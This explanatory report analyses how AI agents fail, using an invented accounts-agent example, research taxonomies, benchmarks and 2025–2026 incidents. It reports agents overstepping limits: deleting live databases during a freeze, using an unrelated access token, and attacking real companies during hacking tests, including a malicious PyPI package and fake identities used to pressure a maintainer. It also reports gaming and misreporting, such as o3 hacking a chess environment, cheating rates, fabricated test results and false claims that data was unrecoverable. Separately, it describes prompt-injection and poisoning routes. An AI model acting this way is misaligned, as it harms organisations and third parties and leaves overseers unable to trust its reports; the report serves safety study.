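# Failure modes of agentic AI systems: misunderstood goals, prompt injection, poisoned data and interaction between agents

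## What is an AI agent, and what counts as a failure of one?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing toward a goal. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer messages and file expenses. A chatbot built on the same model returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent can send an email or change a file itself. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools instead of following a fixed script.

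That freedom makes agents useful but also gives them more ways to fail. An agent may pursue a goal its user did not intend, follow instructions that an outsider planted, rely on corrupted information, or interact badly with other agents.

### The agent loop

An invented example is an accounts agent at a mid-sized company. It reads emails from suppliers and looks up their bank details in a supplier file. It pays invoices of up to £5,000 without asking anyone, and it can hand tasks such as checking an invoice against past orders to a second agent. On Monday a manager types a request to pay the week's invoices.

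*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and the accounts agent would work the same way. Software first assembles the text that the model will read: standing instructions, a definition of each available tool, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give its content. All of this goes into the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each step.

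The model then generates more text, which is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request for software to do something. Here the model calls the email tool to request unread messages from suppliers. Ordinary software executes the call, fetches the emails and appends them to the sequence, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The model reads the whole sequence again, including the emails, and makes its next call, perhaps to look up a supplier's bank details. A later call might make a payment. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call.

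Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request, which could fill the context window. Once the accumulated text passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which the model works from afterwards. By the second pass through the loop, the suppliers' emails are in the same sequence of text as the company's own instructions, and attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in the emails.

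The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, websites and databases the agent acts on, and from the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent. The harness can matter as much as the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which the score of GPT-3.5, now an old model, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when developers ran it in a loop. Liu concludes that anyone assessing an agent should test the model and harness together.

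*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which only collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The accounts agent's email reader is a retrieval tool, and its payment function is an execution tool. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data, to reach tools that other companies wrote. An agent's memory consists of records that it keeps and reads again in later sessions, such as a note that a certain supplier always sends its invoices twice.

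Permissions determine which of the model's proposed actions are carried out. Anthropic's products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A £5,000 payment limit holds whatever the model writes if the payment software enforces it, but a limit that appears only in the agent's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. Permissions may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin points out that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area, but that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

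### When a wrong sentence becomes a wrong action

A person can usually check and correct a false statement from a chatbot. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. For example, an accounts agent that misreads a £480 invoice as £4,800 would pay the larger amount, whereas a chatbot would only show the reader the wrong number.

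A model's behavior in conversation also doesn't reliably predict its behavior with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and 20 fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. When a model had refused a request in chat, the rate at which the matched version with tools led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

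These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, and the versions with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found cases, in all six models it tested, where the model refused a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. With safety reminders in place, 219 such cases remained. Both studies concern users who ask for something harmful rather than agents that fail well-meaning users, but they show that for both problems testers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its words.

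### Causes, events and harms

Suppose the accounts agent pays £4,000 into a stranger's bank account because an email contained a planted instruction. People might call the instruction, the payment or the lost money "the failure", which makes it harder to discuss what went wrong. To avoid this confusion, Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, records cause, event and impact separately, a method taken from how banks manage operational risk. The planted instruction is the cause, the unauthorised payment is the event, and the lost money is the impact, or harm.

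On this account, the failure is the event, in which the agent acts incorrectly or fails to act in a way that someone can observe. Several causes may contribute to one event. Each incident has a single primary event, so that nobody counts it twice, and the record lists every material harm. A potential cause may lead to no event, as when the agent ignores the planted instruction, and an event may do little harm, as when the bank recovers the money. Politano argues that a company can guard against the event without knowing its cause. For example, a payment limit caps the loss from a single payment whether the agent obeyed a fraudster or misread a decimal point.

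Accidents and attacks can produce the same event. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security authority, drew attention to an accident reported by ABC News. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. No attacker appears in the account, and the person harmed had never used the assistant. As an example of an attack, the Directorate describes a phishing email containing instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

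Politano calls an event "unauthorised execution" if an outside adversary triggered the behaviour, and an "autonomous policy violation" if the agent overstepped its limits unprompted. The test is sound, but it makes the label depend on the cause, so two identical payments would get different labels if only one involved an attacker. It is simpler to call both unauthorised payments and record separately whether there was an attacker. That record still matters because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to the defences by changing the wording and trying again.

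### Four causes

The four causes differ in what is wrong: the goal, the source of authority, the information or the interaction.

Goal misunderstanding occurs when an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that differs from what the user meant. For example, a manager might ask an accounts agent to clear the backlog, and the agent might pay invoices that the company is disputing. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who is discussing one record in a database and tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

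Prompt injection occurs when someone with no authority over an agent places text in its input and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. An example is an email that tells the accounts agent to pay an attached invoice at once and skip the usual check.

An agent may also act on false information, even if it understands its task and obeys only the right people. If the supplier file holds a fraudster's bank details, an obedient agent will pay the fraudster. In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the data that a model learns from or that an agent later consults. False information can also be accidental, such as a clerk's typing error in the same file.

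In the last case, the failure comes from the interaction between agents. The accounts agent relies on the second agent to have verified the bank details, but the second agent treats its job as checking the price. Each does its own part properly, yet the payment is misdirected. In such a system, the agent that divides up the task is called the orchestrator, and an agent that receives part of it is called a subagent.

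Authority and information are the easiest to confuse, because a problem with either can arrive in a supplier's email. Kim and colleagues treat planting malicious instructions and planting malicious data, such as false values for a payment, as separate routes of attack. A filter that looks for commands might catch an instruction like "Pay this today" but would probably miss a false claim like "our account number has changed."

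Real incidents often have more than one cause. An agent may read a planted instruction, save it to memory, and treat it a week later as an established fact about the business. A subagent may pass on a false figure from a poisoned document. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) deals with this overlap by sorting 284 attacks from 98 sources into eight classes according to each attack's decisive mechanism. It counts an attack as memory poisoning only if the attack could not work without the corrupted memory, and as a multi-agent attack only if contact between agents is central to it. The same rule works for the four causes, although applying it takes judgement.

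Some failures, such as arithmetic errors, fall outside all four categories. Excessive permissions are a special case because they determine how much damage a wrong action can do, without causing the agent to choose it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries gave excessive permissions their own heading, alongside design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. CISA (2026), a US agency and one of the six, announced the document on 1 May.

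### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a more detailed classification in April 2025. Microsoft said the team catalogued failures from its own tests of the company's agents, had other research, security and product groups refine the list, and interviewed outside agent developers.

Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes and divide them in two ways. First, they separate security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. Second, they separate ten "novel" failures, which are unique to agents, from 17 "existing" ones that agents make more serious. They class prompt injection as existing because it already affected simpler systems, but call it potentially the most significant failure. Their distinction between safety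 and security differs from the one between accident and attack. For example, they class "excessive agency" as a security failure, but illustrate it with a case that involves no attacker, in which an agent dismisses an employee after a manager only asked for advice.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for revising the first version, which was largely a forecast. The first is that by June 2026 the team had done another year of tests, which confirmed some of the predictions and falsified others. The second is the sudden popularity of open-source agent software, above all OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. An audit soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The third is that MCP had become the usual way to connect tools, and 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities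 in MCP-related software appeared in 2025 alone. The fourth is that agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into everyday products.

The revision added seven categories:

- In an agentic supply chain compromise, a plugin, prompt template or tool description from a third party carries instructions that alter the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking occurs when hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without taking over the agent entirely.
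- Inter-agent trust escalation means that a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and an orchestrator accepts the claim unchecked.
- A visual attack on a computer-use agent hides instructions in what the screen displays, for example in an image or in text too small for people to read.
- Session context contamination happens when an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases later steps, though no single step sets off a safeguard.
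- MCP and plugin abuse exploits the connecting protocols themselves, as when a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability or architecture disclosure is the leak of an agent's internal details, such as its tool names or the rules for when it asks for approval, which an attacker can then use.

Six of the seven describe attacks, and the seventh matters mainly because it helps attackers. This emphasis may reflect a red team's job, which is to attack, as much as how agents fail. A similar list drawn from customer complaints would probably contain more misread requests.

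A taxonomy does not show how often a failure happens, because common and rare failures each get one entry. Microsoft reports that its testers got around human approval at "very high frequency", but it does not give the number of attempts, and the testers were trying to get around it. Counts of published attacks do not show how often failures happen either. In the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, attacks on tools and MCP form the largest class by number of distinct attacks, while the class that includes prompt injection appears in the most papers. The review also deliberately excludes ordinary model errors. Neither count includes the times an agent met the same conditions and worked properly, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

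## How does an agent come to pursue something its user did not mean?

A manager tells the accounts agent to "clear the overdue invoices", meaning to pay them. The agent, which can also edit the company's list of unpaid invoices, deletes the overdue ones and reports that nothing is overdue. The suppliers have not been paid, and the company has lost its record of what it owes them.

Even without an attacker, an agent can pursue something its user did not mean, or fail in a similar way. This can happen in five ways. The instruction may be ambiguous. The user may leave a limit unstated. The agent may meet the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. A goal learned in training may not fit the new situation. Or the agent may lose track of or override a limit that the user did state.

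### Five routes to the wrong goal

"Clear" can mean pay, delete or archive. The agent has to act on one reading, and the rest of the context window affects which one. Reminders from suppliers make payment more likely, while an earlier complaint from the manager about a cluttered list makes deletion more likely.

The manager may also leave out a limit that seems too obvious to mention, such as not paying an invoice that the company is disputing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps. For each of 48 computer tasks, the researchers wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the limits were vague or missing. Five models, each running in four harnesses, made 20,160 attempts. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the researchers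 gave no reply. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended limits fell by 73.0. Some fall was inevitable, because the researchers scored agents against limits that some versions never stated. But the agents still mostly finished the work, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

Now suppose the manager asks the agent to bring the number of overdue invoices down to zero. The agent could meet that target by deleting them, which would defeat its purpose. This is specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. In a well-known example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game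 gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

Gaming the reward that a model receives in training is usually called reward hacking, though many researchers now use that term for any cheating on a task. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such loopholes. Language models also exploit loopholes after training. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. In Ward's account, the models were told only to win, so the case involves an unstated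 limit on how to win as well as a gamed measure.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the measure is right. A model learns a goal that fits everything it met in training but leads to different behaviour from the intended goal in new conditions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game that rewarded the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave an example the same year with a language model, Gopher. They gave it worked examples of sums in which it had to ask the user for the value of unknown letters. Given a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?"

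An accounts agent could go wrong in this way if its training included many office tasks in which an empty list meant the work was finished. It might have learned to empty lists instead of finishing the work. This is hard to confirm in a commercial agent, because an investigator would need to know what the training rewarded and then test the agent where the two goals conflict. The clearest demonstrations come from small settings that researchers built for the purpose.

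Finally, the agent may break a limit that the manager stated. Suppose the manager's first message on Monday includes the words "don't delete anything without checking with me". Two hundred emails later, the harness shortens the accumulated text, as Codex does, and the shorter version omits that sentence, so the agent no longer has the limit. Or the sentence is still in the context window, but the agent deletes a record to get past an obstacle. A log of exactly what the model read before each step would show which case occurred. If the limit was lost, the harness should repeat standing limits every time it shortens the text. Repetition may do little if the agent had the limit in front of it and broke it.

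### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software through conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

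The agent's error was therefore to break a limit that its user had stated, apparently more than once. The published accounts do not show whether the instruction was still in the context window at the time.

The damage also depended on Replit's setup, which let the agent send destructive commands to the live database despite the freeze. Afterwards Replit separated the databases and made rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

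The backups, however, worked. The agent told Lemkin that nothing could restore the data, and he seems at first to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried it and got the data back. According to the AI Incident Database's page on *SaaStr*, the agent had reportedly also fabricated test results.

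### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single call, which took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and used it. The OECD's AI-written incident summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. That description fits Crane's account poorly, because the agent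 seems to have understood the job but responded to an obstacle with a drastic step that nobody had requested.

Other people's design choices made that step much more damaging. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realised that it also authorised the deletion of live storage. Railway's system did not require confirmation before a deletion. It also kept each volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted its backups too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

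The agent's decision would have been harmless if the token had been limited to web addresses. A backup stored elsewhere would have greatly reduced the damage, as the rollback did for Lemkin.

### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had violated. News reports quoted these statements as if they revealed why the agents had acted.

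A model generates a confession as it does any other text, by producing a plausible reply to its context window, which by then holds a record of the deletion and a question from an upset user. It has no dependable record of the computation that led to the deletion. "Panicked" is a common word in human accounts of accidents, and an apology is a likely answer to an accusing question. The reply may be right, but nobody can tell from the reply alone. In the same conversation, Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to check. The Verge also advised readers to treat parts of the PocketOS story with caution because they came from the chatbot.

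The list of broken rules shows only that the rules were available to the model when Crane asked for an explanation, not that they had affected the agent's choice or that the agent had weighed them and decided to go ahead.

Agents do not always admit wrongdoing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) challenged models that had broken the rules of its tests, and CyberScoop reports that they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Better evidence comes from the log of tool calls, the text that the model generated before it acted, and rerunning the task with one detail changed. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of cases where a model took a forbidden shortcut, its written reasoning explicitly justified it. That reasoning may be incomplete, but it was not a response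 to an accusation.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which covers 20 models. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of scores.

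| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, where the task was to free up storage shared by several teams, an agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have gamed the measure or crossed a limit that nobody had stated, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

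The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also come from 25 chosen scenarios, so a company can't assume it would see a rate of 0.8% in its own accounts department.

Some leading models have shown higher rates in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of text and going outside stated limits counts as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Across 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Models also routinely failed to mention what they had done. That omission may be worse for a user than the shortcut,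 because the user can't tell an undisclosed workaround from a finished job.

User complaints suggest that agents which do more than they were asked trouble people more often than agents which game a score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. "Overeagerness" appears in 43.4% of them, destructive actions in 17.2% and reward hacking in 6.0%. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a cheated test they never noticed.

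### When a question is worth asking

Many of these failures would not happen if the agent asked first. Whether it should ask depends on a comparison of costs.

Suppose the accounts agent assigns a 90% probability to "delete" as the meaning of "clear", and 10% to "pay". Deleting the invoices by mistake would cost the company £2,000 in late fees and staff time. Acting on the likeliest reading then has an expected cost of 10% of £2,000, or £200. A question costs perhaps £5 of the manager's time. The agent should ask, even though it is probably right. In general, let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading is correct, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Asking is better when

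*c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With these figures, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.75% sure. But if it can move the invoices to an archive and restore them with one click, a mistake might cost only £10. The expected cost of acting then falls to £1, so the agent should archive the invoices and then tell the manager. An agent should therefore ask much more readily before a deletion or a payment than before a search.

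Asking the user may also fail to produce a useful answer. If only a fraction *q* of questions get one, the value of asking falls to *q* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. In a typical case from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

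The downside of asking a question also depends on what other tasks are under way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need one person's attention. An agent that searches for a missing fact on its own leaves that person free to help with other tasks, but an agent that has other work can ask at once and do that work while it waits.

The hardest quantity to get right is *p*. An agent that assigns 99.9% to the wrong reading will not ask the user what they meant, however carefully it calculates. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) removed information from software tasks and found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Interacting with a simulated user improved the models' performance by up to 74%.

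### Whether agents ask in practice

Studies from 2026 show that agents still ask too few questions, and often the wrong ones. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents software and database tasks with gaps in the information that became apparent only during the work. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had a tool for asking questions but had to decide when to use it, the figure fell to 4–24%.

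Newer models still often fail to ask about what the user left out. In *PersonaCUABench*, users were most likely to leave things out when they wanted information, yet only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the test, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate a phone. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the information that only the user had, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary.

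A correct result can hide the fact that an agent guessed. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting information. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successful results rested partly on guesses, because the agent had not obtained all the facts it needed. An accounts agent that passes a test by guessing the right bank account may guess the wrong one next time.

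Agents can do much better when they are able to ask the user questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Without contact with the client, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of the tasks. This rose to 49% when it could question a simulated client before starting, and to 75% when it had complete requirements from the outset. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% with questions. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so the results do not show how readily agents would ask unprompted. Even when the client had fully explained the requirements, models later misstated between 2.8% and 6.4% of them.

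### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked about every invoice would save the manager no work. Trinh and colleagues observe that an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the job by hand, so their score penalises both asking needless questions and failing to ask necessary ones. After answering forty pointless questions, a manager may also approve a deletion without reading the request.

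Simple methods for deciding when to ask the user a question tend to ask too few or too many. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when the model alone decides whether to ask. An older method generates several versions of a program and asks about differences in their behavior, but many of these questions are unnecessary.

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was available for questions. In others, they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The agent gained more from each question when the instructions made the user sound busier.

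Training can also improve which questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded a model for questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The trained model matched GPT-5's success rate on incomplete software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, including clear instructions that needed no question.

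### Limits, plans and training against cheating

Questions are less useful against unstated limits, because an agent that doesn't notice a limit is missing won't ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question in their test had received a full answer, the agents would have finished more work, but most violations of the limits would have remained. Users therefore need to write down the limits they take for granted. For the accounts agent, this could be one sentence: "Pay only undisputed invoices, and never delete a record."

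Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with increasingly strict instructions against cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no such instruction to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. In four models the instruction made cheating more common, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

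A plan shown before any action gives the user a chance to catch a wrong reading of the task. "I will delete 43 invoices" would have alerted the manager at once. But an agent may not follow a request for a plan. Lemkin had asked for one, and Replit's agent went ahead with the deletion without showing it to him first. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents checked with the user in 78% of cases where the user had asked to review an action first. Protecting the user in the other 22% would require software that blocks the action until someone approves it.

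Developers can also train models not to cheat, and the low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table suggest that this can work. AISI's researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspect that training methods explain why some models cheat more than others. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

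The improvement may not hold when the work gets harder. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to reach. Closing loopholes in the environment was a more direct remedy, and simple changes of this kind cut the rate of cheating by 87.7% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. In the accounts department, the equivalent is to count an invoice as cleared only when the bank confirms the payment, so that deleting an invoice no longer lowers the total.

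## Did the agents in the 2026 incidents misunderstand, or press on regardless?

Suppose the manager gives the accounts agent a trial run. The manager tells it to pay every invoice on a list, and says that the bank connection is a simulation, so no real money will move. By mistake, the connection is live. After the third payment, a supplier emails to thank the company for the money.

The agent has misread its situation if it takes the email for part of the exercise and carries on, and has disregarded it if it writes that the money may be real and then makes the fourth payment anyway. The payments look the same in the bank's records, but an investigator can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the task with clearer evidence that the money is real. An agent that had misread its situation should then stop paying, while one that disregards it may change what it writes but keep paying.

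Investigators faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after agents in safety tests acted on the systems of real organisations.

### What the models had been told

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

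All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the internet connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

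In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete the exercise against its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name online, and attacked it instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into a real company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

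In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It argued that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

A false briefing is a weaker explanation in two similar cases. OpenAI's models had to exploit a flaw to get out. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's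 maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But the agent acted the same way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### The September reassessment

On 9 September, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis. The company wrote that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements alone. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

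The new diagnosis has two parts. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing to attempt the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic tested for them in four ways. Researchers read the reasoning the models had written before each action. They interrupted recorded runs to ask the model questions, such as whether its actions might affect real systems. They edited the record of a run and let the model continue from there to see whether its behaviour changed. They also used interpretability tools, which try to describe a model's internal activity in words.

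In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation and judged whether it came from a real system. They labelled 79% of the results as probably real. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as simulated in 72% of cases and had not addressed the question in the other 27%.

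Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but bias doesn't explain the whole gap between 79% and 1%. The copies were asked a direct question, which nobody had asked during the run. They also saw each result without the preceding text, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Trusting that statement would have produced some of the gap even in an unbiased reader.

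The change in the model's answers over time is harder to attribute to the briefing. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and was near zero when the model published the package. The briefing had not changed, while evidence that the internet was real had grown.

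The edited runs give the best evidence that the model pressed on regardless. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against the target stayed at about 45%. Misunderstanding therefore cannot be the main explanation here.

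However, Mythos 5 did hold back when it was told outright that the system was real, though not when it only had strong grounds to suspect it. When Anthropic added one line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the context window, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started.

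The interpretability tools added little evidence. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning before 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those cases a tool found a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive because the tools can produce made-up content.

### The same briefing, different failures

When researchers interrupted Opus 4.7's run and asked about the company, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, not simulated. But in 75% of answers it also said it had permission to access the company's system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and could be reached from within it.

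Edited runs support this account. Adding a registration record that showed the company was long established barely changed the share of runs in which the model acted on the company's system, from 69% to 67%. A banner on the company's site saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was wrong about its authority, and changed its behaviour when corrected. Its fault was hardly ever checking. In reruns of the key moments, its reasoning included a question about who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

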